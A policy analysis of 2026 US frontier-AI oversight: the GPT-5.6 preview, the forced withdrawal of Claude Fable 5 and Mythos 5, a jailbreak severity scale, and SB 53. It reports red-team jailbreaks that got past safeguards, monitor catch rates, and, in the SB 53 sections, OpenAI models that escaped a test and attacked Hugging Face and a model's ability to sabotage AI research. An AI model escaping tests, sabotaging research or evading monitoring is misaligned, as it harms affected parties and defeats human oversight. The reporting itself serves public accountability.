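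Officials wanted early access to identify threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before a model spread. One of Axios' sources said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that it wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards for such models. That concern answers only part of Altman's complaint. It is a reason to test safeguards, and perhaps to keep the first group of users small, but it doesn't explain why officials should have a say over which companies get access. They might, however, know of security risks at a particular company that OpenAI doesn't know about.

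Critics were more worried about how the government made its decisions. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, described the arrangement since Mythos as an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime". Brad Carson, who heads a political group that supports AI safety, told Gold that the government can legitimately recall dangerous AI models but must do so openly and fairly. It was also unclear who was in charge, since the White House had made the request to OpenAI while the Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic.

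These criticisms are persuasive whether or not the pause was wise. A formal licensing system would normally include published criteria and a way to appeal. OpenAI had neither, and the companies that missed the preview had no way to find out why.

### How dangerous was the model?

Some evidence supported the comparison with Mythos. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in seven of ten attempts. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5, had succeeded twice, and the newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded six times in a test of the same length. OpenAI called Sol competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known browser flaw into a working attack.

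Other tests showed a much smaller advance. Irregular, a private security firm, rated Sol's hacking as equal to GPT-5.5's or slightly better. Sol succeeded in 28% of attempts at the firm's long attack scenarios, about three percentage points more than GPT-5.5. It also found serious new flaws in widely used software, including one that let a malicious phone app read other apps' private data, but GPT-5.5 had found the most severe ones too. In OpenAI's own tests on hardened software, including web browsers, Sol produced parts of an attack but never a complete one.

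GPT-5.5 was already on general sale, and the government had not asked OpenAI to restrict it. Judging by Irregular's results, officials held back a model that added little to what attackers could already buy. UK AISI's results support caution more strongly, although ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. A public threshold would have shown which kind of evidence officials considered decisive, but in June they did not yet have any threshold.

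### Testing during the preview

CAISI ran additional tests on GPT-5.6 during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions, according to Axios. Neither CAISI nor OpenAI has described the results in any detail, so public evidence doesn't show whether CAISI's work improved the model or only reassured officials.

OpenAI published one system card at the start of the preview and another at general release, and comparing them gives a rough picture of what else changed. Before the preview began, OpenAI had completed its largest automated test, a search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on a standard AI chip. The best jailbreak it found succeeded at 10% of hacking tasks at first and at none after fixes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) and the later card both report these figures.

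The later card has two new sections on outside attempts to break the safeguards. One describes the work of the four private organisations that had started on 3 June. They could read the reasoning of the program that monitors conversations and see immediately how the filters had classified each request, advantages that real attackers would not have. OpenAI said it dealt with everything the testers found before launch. If these testers worked until general release, the clearest benefit of the delay is that the preview lengthened their time from 23 days to 36.

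UK AISI, which had similar access, found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks did not seem to reduce the model's hacking ability. OpenAI worked to block the specific methods UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. General release went ahead despite this expectation. Officials had said they wanted adequate safeguards, but they evidently did not require safeguards that experts couldn't break.

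OpenAI launched Sol with stricter filters that blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as the filters on its earlier models. OpenAI knew the filters would also block some harmless work, so it gave users a button to retry a request on a weaker model. It is not publicly known whether the government asked for these measures. The monitoring system's measured performance barely changed during the preview. It caught 81.6% of the dangerous cyber examples in OpenAI's test set according to the first card, and 80.6% according to the second.

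### The unpublished framework

By late July, companies still did not know how the permanent scheme would work. In *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, Hess (2026) listed the open questions as the exact review process, the definition of a frontier model, and whether the scheme was really voluntary.

The administration met its 1 August deadline but answered none of these questions in public. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The White House arranged to discuss the framework with industry partners on 4 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

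In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Two advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, led the coalition. Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, reported that selected technology companies had previewed the framework in August and that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of those conversations.

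CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and it apparently has not been published since. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the June order's government scrutiny with the White House's later approach, the safety accord of 29 September, which Trump described as corporate "self-policing".

### Later models

The secrecy makes it hard to follow what happened to later models. OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for the American review, but neither the company nor the government has said how long the review took or whether it delayed the launch. OpenAI had also paused work on the model in August because of its own test results, which would make the review's effect difficult to isolate.

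Astra's visible wait between release to its first partners and release to paying users was shorter than GPT-5.6's, even though OpenAI considered Astra's hacking abilities much more dangerous. This doesn't necessarily mean that the review had become quicker. GPT-5.6's 13-day wait came after OpenAI had announced the model, so the public could see it. Under the order, the government's 30 days come before release to partners, when the public may not know that a model is finished, so if the scheme works as written, its longest delays will be the least visible.

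It is not publicly known whether the government reviewed Google's Gemini 4 or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, or whether a review delayed either release. In September a senior official described early US access as the policy for every new frontier model, which suggests that reviews took place. But participation is voluntary, and a launch that seemed smooth could have followed a month of government testing or none.

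### Who gains from secrecy?

The security case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. If the tasks were public, developers could train their models on them, and scores would then mean little. The tasks might also reveal which weaknesses American agencies know how to exploit. The case for keeping the threshold secret is less clear. Publishing it would help developers plan, but attackers could combine it with published decisions about particular models to learn which ones the NSA thought most useful.

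The reasons for keeping the tests secret do not apply to the procedure. The order classifies the benchmarking process but does not require the framework to be classified. Officials could explain when the 30 days begin, how they choose partners and what happens if a developer disagrees with them without revealing any tests. Knowing these rules would help every developer without helping foreign hackers.

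Developers that took part in the August preview currently have an advantage because they can start the review early enough to run it alongside their own tests, which can reduce the delay to zero in the testing formula. A company that learns of the requirements only when its model is finished may have to wait the full 30 days. Large companies can also handle the process more easily. OpenAI could keep experts in Washington for as long as officials had questions, while a small developer might have nobody to send.

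For now, few small companies have a model anywhere near the threshold, and one that does can ask the government for a decision. But UK AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. Unless the NSA keeps raising the threshold, some developers of open-weight models will soon have covered models. They also have the most to lose from uncertainty, because they cannot take back published weights if officials later decide that the model needed a review.

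Secrecy also affects customers. The companies in the GPT-5.6 preview could use the model 13 days before most of their competitors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the government can assess which organisations qualify as trusted partners, and proposes that NIST publish criteria based on an organisation's function. A hospital network or an electricity company could then at least judge whether to apply.

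According to the same analysis, the NSA's director both sets the benchmark and decides which models meet it, so no independent expert is in a position to catch a mistake. Publishing the benchmark would not solve this. The analysis proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the process. They already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money, so they could provide an outside check without making the tests public. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that this would take extra time but considers the delay manageable. The centres could check the benchmark itself between releases without holding anyone up, but a second opinion on each model would have to fit into the 30 days or extend them.

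## The forced withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The voluntary review of June 2026 applied only to models that developers had not yet released. When officials became alarmed about Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which customers were already using, they turned to export-control law, and Anthropic shut both models down worldwide. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this as the first time government intervention had suspended general access to a model.

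### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went only to selected partners. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on safeguards. The US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff then spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, though UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

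The withdrawal began with a warning from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of frontier models from all developers, according to Fortune (2026).

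Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Someone at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave it 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without giving details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

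The letter did not bar American users, but Anthropic cut off everyone because the letter took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Separating users would have been hard even with more time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that customers had built the models into internal tools and automated agents, which foreign employees might use without logging in to Anthropic's service. A shutdown seems to have been the intention anyway. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night when he realised what the letter meant, and Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal.

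| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since launch | Days since the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | 0 | |
| 12 June | Lutnick's letter arrives and Anthropic disables both models | 3 | 0 |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again | 17 | 14 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models | 21 | 18 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | 22 | 19 |

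Fable 5 was therefore off the market for 19 of its first 22 days. Press counts range from 18 to 20 days, depending on the end date they use and whether they include both the first and last day. The letter clearly caused the gap, because the model was already on sale and Anthropic wanted to keep selling it. Some subscribers lost fewer than 19 days of access, since Anthropic had already intended to remove Fable 5 from their plans on 23 June. It put the model back in those plans on 1 July and later extended the offer to 12 July.

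Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the partial return on 26 June covered more than 100 American companies and agencies. That was about half the number that had used Mythos models before the shutdown. Anthropic was still discussing foreign partners' access with the government on 30 June, although it no longer needed a licence to serve them.

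### The export-control letter

US export rules, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers, cover "technology" as well as goods. This includes information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled product. Sharing such technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's own country. For example, if a California company gives controlled designs to a Canadian employee who isn't a permanent US resident, the law treats this much like sending them to Canada. Anthropic's own foreign staff therefore lost access to the models too, including any who could have helped repair them.

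New export controls usually go through public rule-making. The bureau can avoid that delay by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence from now on. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, told Congress in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one.

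Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might help the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that there was reason for concern about those services, but knows of no precedent for using the rule to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

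It is also unsettled whether using a model remotely is an export. A model's weights fit the definition of technology best, but customers never receive them, only answers to their questions. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau advised that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

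The government has two possible replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the first, that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. According to the essay, this is probably not enough, because export rules do not treat giving a foreigner the machine-readable version of a program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the original source code from it. Rozenshtein raises the second, that particular answers, such as help with a cyberattack, could themselves be controlled technology. This argument supports a ban on dangerous answers better than a ban on all use, unless Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from safe ones.

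No court has decided whether the government's argument is valid. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government can therefore try the same argument against another developer.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

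The administration feared that foreign military or intelligence agencies could bypass the safeguards, as Amazon had. An official told Axios that no other company's models were as dangerous as Mythos. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed controls after he refused. Another person familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said that promptly fixing or pausing the model would have prevented the shutdown.

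Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. The company also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to force a withdrawal, no developer could release anything, because nobody knows how to prevent every jailbreak.

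Many outside specialists sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her and judged that the model had done ordinary defensive work, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. In her own statement, she asked the government to restore defenders' access so they could find flaws before attackers did. She also signed an open letter with more than 100 other specialists, led by Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, SC Media reports.

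The comparison with other models is strong evidence that this jailbreak gave attackers little, but weaker evidence about Fable 5's safeguards as a whole. The underlying model could do far more than Amazon's report showed, and if researchers could get past a filter within days, officials could reasonably worry about what a foreign intelligence service might do in months. UK AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak added to that concern. But UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale. Officials could defend treating the models differently only by showing that, without safeguards, Fable 5 was much more dangerous than GPT-5.5, and they have not published the evidence.

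It isn't clear how much evidence officials had. Kessler denied that the decision was "based on a phone call" and said the government had assessed the risks itself, pointing to the role of CAISI, its testing body. Lutnick's letter came less than a day after Amazon's call, which left little time for new tests, although officials could draw on what they had learned before launch. The Commerce Department had treated the original safeguards as inadequate, but Anthropic has since said that CAISI tested both those and the improved ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

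Politics may also have played a part. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier that year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about the administration's motives.

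### The terms of return

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem. According to a US official quoted by Axios, CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first changes, and the heads of various agencies approved later changes one by one. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown went through the models' behavior under stress line by line with government specialists.

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first because officials could approve its users by name. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) interprets the continued ban on Fable 5 as a sign that the government was still wary of making the technology widely available, even with limits. Lutnick's letter of 26 June also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, who had lost access 14 days earlier. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's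 Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless programming requests more often, passing them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Within days of Fable 5's return, users complained that it handled coding tasks and basic biology questions less well than before. The added protection therefore made the model less useful for programmers, although Anthropic said the method it blocked had never posed much danger.

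In a letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed what Anthropic had agreed to do in return. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic must look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or if circumstances change, according to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The second ground is broad enough that the department could force Anthropic to withdraw its models again even if it keeps every promise.

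Anthropic also offered to give government testers expanded early access to new models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help. It promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, let them test the fixes, and set aside computing power for government research. Much of this extends earlier practice, since officials had already tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The duty to report misuse after release is a bigger change, because it gives the government regular information about how a model performs once customers are using it.

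### A scale for jailbreaks

The June dispute was partly about how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model, and there was no agreed way to measure severity. Anthropic responded with a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank ordinary software flaws.

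The scale scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives attackers abilities well beyond those of existing tools |
| Breadth | The same method works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the method into a working attack takes little effort or skill |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily find or obtain the method |

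Anthropic adds up the four scores to give a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is level 0 whatever its other scores. Evaluators can raise the final level but can't lower it. They can raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software or if a repair will take a long time.

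Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have scored high. The same jailbreak would be level 0 today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. If Anthropic is right that other models could do everything in Amazon's report, the jailbreak in that report would probably be level 0 too.

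This is a sensible way to judge a withdrawal, since removing one model achieves little if attackers can use another. But it has the same weakness as OpenAI's clause about rivals. As more developers release models with a dangerous ability, a jailbreak that unlocks it in another model counts for less, even if attacks are becoming more common. The result also depends on who chooses the comparison. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about whether other models were as dangerous as Fable 5, and a numerical scale would not have settled that disagreement. The government also does not have to use the scale.

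### Would the next developer cooperate?

Anthropic had let government experts test Fable 5's safeguards, and someone close to the company told Axios that officials knew the release date and did not object. CEPA's description of the model as "cleared" overstates the government's role, because nobody was responsible for approving it. The tests did not protect Anthropic when Amazon complained. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objects that the administration bypassed the voluntary review it had chosen only ten days earlier and instead used the fastest and least accountable tool it had.

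In the testing formula, the risk of a forced withdrawal gives a developer a reason to test longer only if testing reduces that risk. Suppose the risk adds $100 million to the hypothetical developer's expected loss. If testing reduces it at the same rate as the developer's other risks, the best testing time rises from 6.4 weeks to 7.3. If the government is just as likely to withdraw a well-tested model as a poorly tested one, the best time stays at 6.4 weeks, even though the developer is worse off.

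The way the problem came to light could also discourage openness. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and a business partner, yet its researchers' finding led to the shutdown within a day. Other developers might respond by limiting who can test their models, or by drawing less attention to their models' hacking abilities. They could instead try to hear about problems before officials do, as Anthropic did by offering researchers a direct way to report jailbreaks in Fable 5 and setting up a team to watch for serious reports around the clock.

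On the other hand, the shutdown gave developers a strong reason to stay on good terms with the government. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they avoid the voluntary review. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the threat of another shutdown was especially damaging for Anthropic, which had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. A delay before launch is also easier to manage than a sudden withdrawal. OpenAI's customers waited 13 days for the general release of GPT-5.6, but they did not have to replace a model already built into their products.

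According to the government, Anthropic's mistake was to resist after the launch, so the lesson for other developers is to act quickly when officials call. This gives developers a reason to cooperate, but it rewards compliance more than careful testing. It also favors cooperation with whoever can shut a model down. UK AISI had also helped test Fable 5, but its work could not keep the model on sale. That may be one reason Anthropic later released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access first.

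The shutdown probably made early contact with US officials more attractive to developers and the tests less valuable to them. A rule that stated what evidence could justify a withdrawal, and gave the developer time to respond, would restore some of that value. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick in a letter on 18 June whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, and whether the department had judged other models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing two days before the shutdown, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, and Anthropic still said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

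## US state disclosure laws and the federal effort to override them

In June 2026 federal officials decided case by case what Anthropic and OpenAI had to do, but California already had a general law on frontier models. SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish their own rules for testing, follow them, and report the results by the day a model launches. It sets no waiting period or minimum length for testing, and it gives no official the power to hold back a model. It can still delay a launch, because a developer can't truthfully report the results of a test it hasn't finished.

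California had nearly adopted a stricter law. SB 1047 would have imposed safety and testing duties on developers of large models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and set up a working group to study the subject. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, cites the group's work and lets developers choose their tests.

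### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). President Biden's reporting duty used the same threshold. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue (including affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

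A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable risks that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or help cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only incidents that involve one of three things count: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. The framework must explain how the developer sets danger thresholds, uses outside evaluators and reviews test results before deciding whether to release a model, but the law doesn't specify any thresholds or tests. If a developer makes an important change to its framework, it must publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

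A developer must publish a report no later than the launch of a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card is enough if it contains this information. Release to trusted partners generally counts as a launch, unless the partners' main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so in a staged release the report is due at the first stage. Calling a model "experimental" does not postpone the deadline. If the law had applied in March 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the computing threshold, Google's model card would have been about three weeks late.

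Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Under the law's narrow definition, stolen model weights or a loss of control count only if someone dies or is hurt. Only one category requires no actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The office keeps the reports confidential but must publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027. Large developers also send it regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

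SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or their managers. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report concerns internally. These protections matter for testing because employees can often tell whether a developer ran a promised test properly, while outsiders rarely can.

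The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a first for a state law. An auditor could check whether a developer's tests matched its published account of them, which a reader of a system card can't do. California has also passed laws to create a validation process for AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring.

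### When a promise becomes a duty

Before SB 53, a developer that skipped a test in its own framework risked mainly criticism. In California it now also breaks the law, but the fine is small compared with the cost of waiting. For example, a developer's framework might promise 6.4 weeks of tests before a close rival appears and raises the cost of delay to $40 million a week. Under the testing formula, the best testing time then falls to 3.7 weeks, and keeping the promise costs the developer about $31 million more than breaking it. A single $1 million fine would not make up that difference, though the developer might face several if each skipped test counts as a separate violation. The damage to its reputation could also cost far more than the fine.

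The law may also lead developers to promise less. They write their own frameworks, so they can reduce their legal risk by using vaguer words. The attorney general can enforce a commitment to run a particular test before every release much more easily than a commitment to "appropriate" testing. Developers must explain important changes to their frameworks, which makes weakened commitments more visible but does not prevent them.

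### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI was accused of breaking its Preparedness Framework within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In early February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for hacking under the framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls this a precaution. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests, so OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the High level.

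The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards the framework required at that level. These safeguards were meant to protect against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when a model combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. OpenAI also said that its tests and experts had found no long-range autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

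The system card contains evidence for both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the security firm Irregular found that the model could not solve any of the firm's longer, multi-stage scenarios. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that it was better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research when told to, though it seldom acted deceptively. The model was therefore more autonomous than its predecessors, but perhaps not autonomous enough to trigger the safeguards under OpenAI's interpretation of when they apply.

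A court would first have to decide whose reading of the ambiguous wording was right, and ambiguity usually makes a violation harder to prove. If the framework did require the safeguards, an honest misreading would not excuse OpenAI. SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework.

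No official finding has become public. The attorney general's office told Fortune in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* that the Midas Project's founder said those models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. But the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, so it doesn't establish what GPT-5.3-Codex could do five months earlier.

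On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, which rest on older and more general laws than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests and missed signs that agents were escaping. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It is unclear whether the attack met SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, and fines under that law would have been small for a company of OpenAI's size. A successful nuisance case could therefore change how developers test more than SB 53, which California wrote for that purpose.

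### Frameworks and system cards after January 2026

The timing of system cards does not clearly show whether SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, improved reporting. OpenAI published cards after that date, at the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex and at the start of the GPT-5.6 preview, but it had also published one for GPT-5 in August 2025. Google and xAI, whose reports had been late or missing in early and mid-2025, published them at launch that November. SB 53 was then law but not yet in force, and similar duties under the European code had already begun to apply. Google and xAI may have been preparing for either set of rules or responding to criticism.

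There are also signs that developers are promising less. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on legal compliance and described its Preparedness Framework as including practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". Having two documents lets a company make broad safety promises while keeping its legal commitments narrow. It could then argue that only the narrow commitments are enforceable, though OpenAI has not been reported to argue this. The boundary has confused at least one journalist. Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in February and the Preparedness Framework as voluntary in July.

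Anthropic moved some of its commitments into a list of non-binding goals in February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The timing fits the theory that making promises legally enforceable discourages companies from making firm ones, but Anthropic gave other reasons. Vague wording also predates the law. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards did not specify how certain OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

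OpenAI's pause over Astra in August 2026 is the best example since January of a framework affecting development. SB 53 had made it risky to ignore the framework's rule on developing Critical models. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cited the Hugging Face attack, which might have caused a pause on its own. OpenAI's planned rewrite of the framework will be a better test of whether developers weaken their promises when those promises are legally enforceable, because the company will be writing it with SB 53 already in effect.

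### The federal effort to override state laws

Congress can override state laws, a power called pre-emption. Since 2025, supporters of competitiveness-oriented policy have tried to get Congress to use it, arguing that different rules in 50 states would slow American companies down. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December President Trump signed an order that sought to limit state AI laws by other means, and Congress has considered several bills since. The table draws mainly on Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

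| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | Would have stopped states enforcing their own AI laws | Removed by the Senate in July 2025 |
| Order of December 2025 | Creates a Justice Department task force to sue states; denies some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws | In force |
| Great American AI Act | Would block state laws on how developers build models for three years | Draft of June 2026, since split into separate bills |
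| FRONTIER Act | Would require public safety information, risk plans, incident reports and independent reviews | Introduced on 23 July 2026; no floor vote; sponsors rewriting its pre-emption clause |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Would require developers to submit their most advanced models for testing before release | Introduced in autumn 2025; not enacted |

The December order does not cancel any state law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that creating the task force did not change companies' duties, because the government still has to win in court or persuade Congress to act. The task force does not appear to have sued over SB 53.

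The main court fight has been over a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. The law has little to do with testing frontier models. xAI sued to block it, and in April 2026 the Justice Department asked to join the case, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. A judge suspended enforcement later that month at the request of both sides, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one in May, before any ruling on the suits. xAI also sued over a California law on disclosing training data. A district court refused to block that law while the case continued, and xAI's appeal was pending in the spring, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

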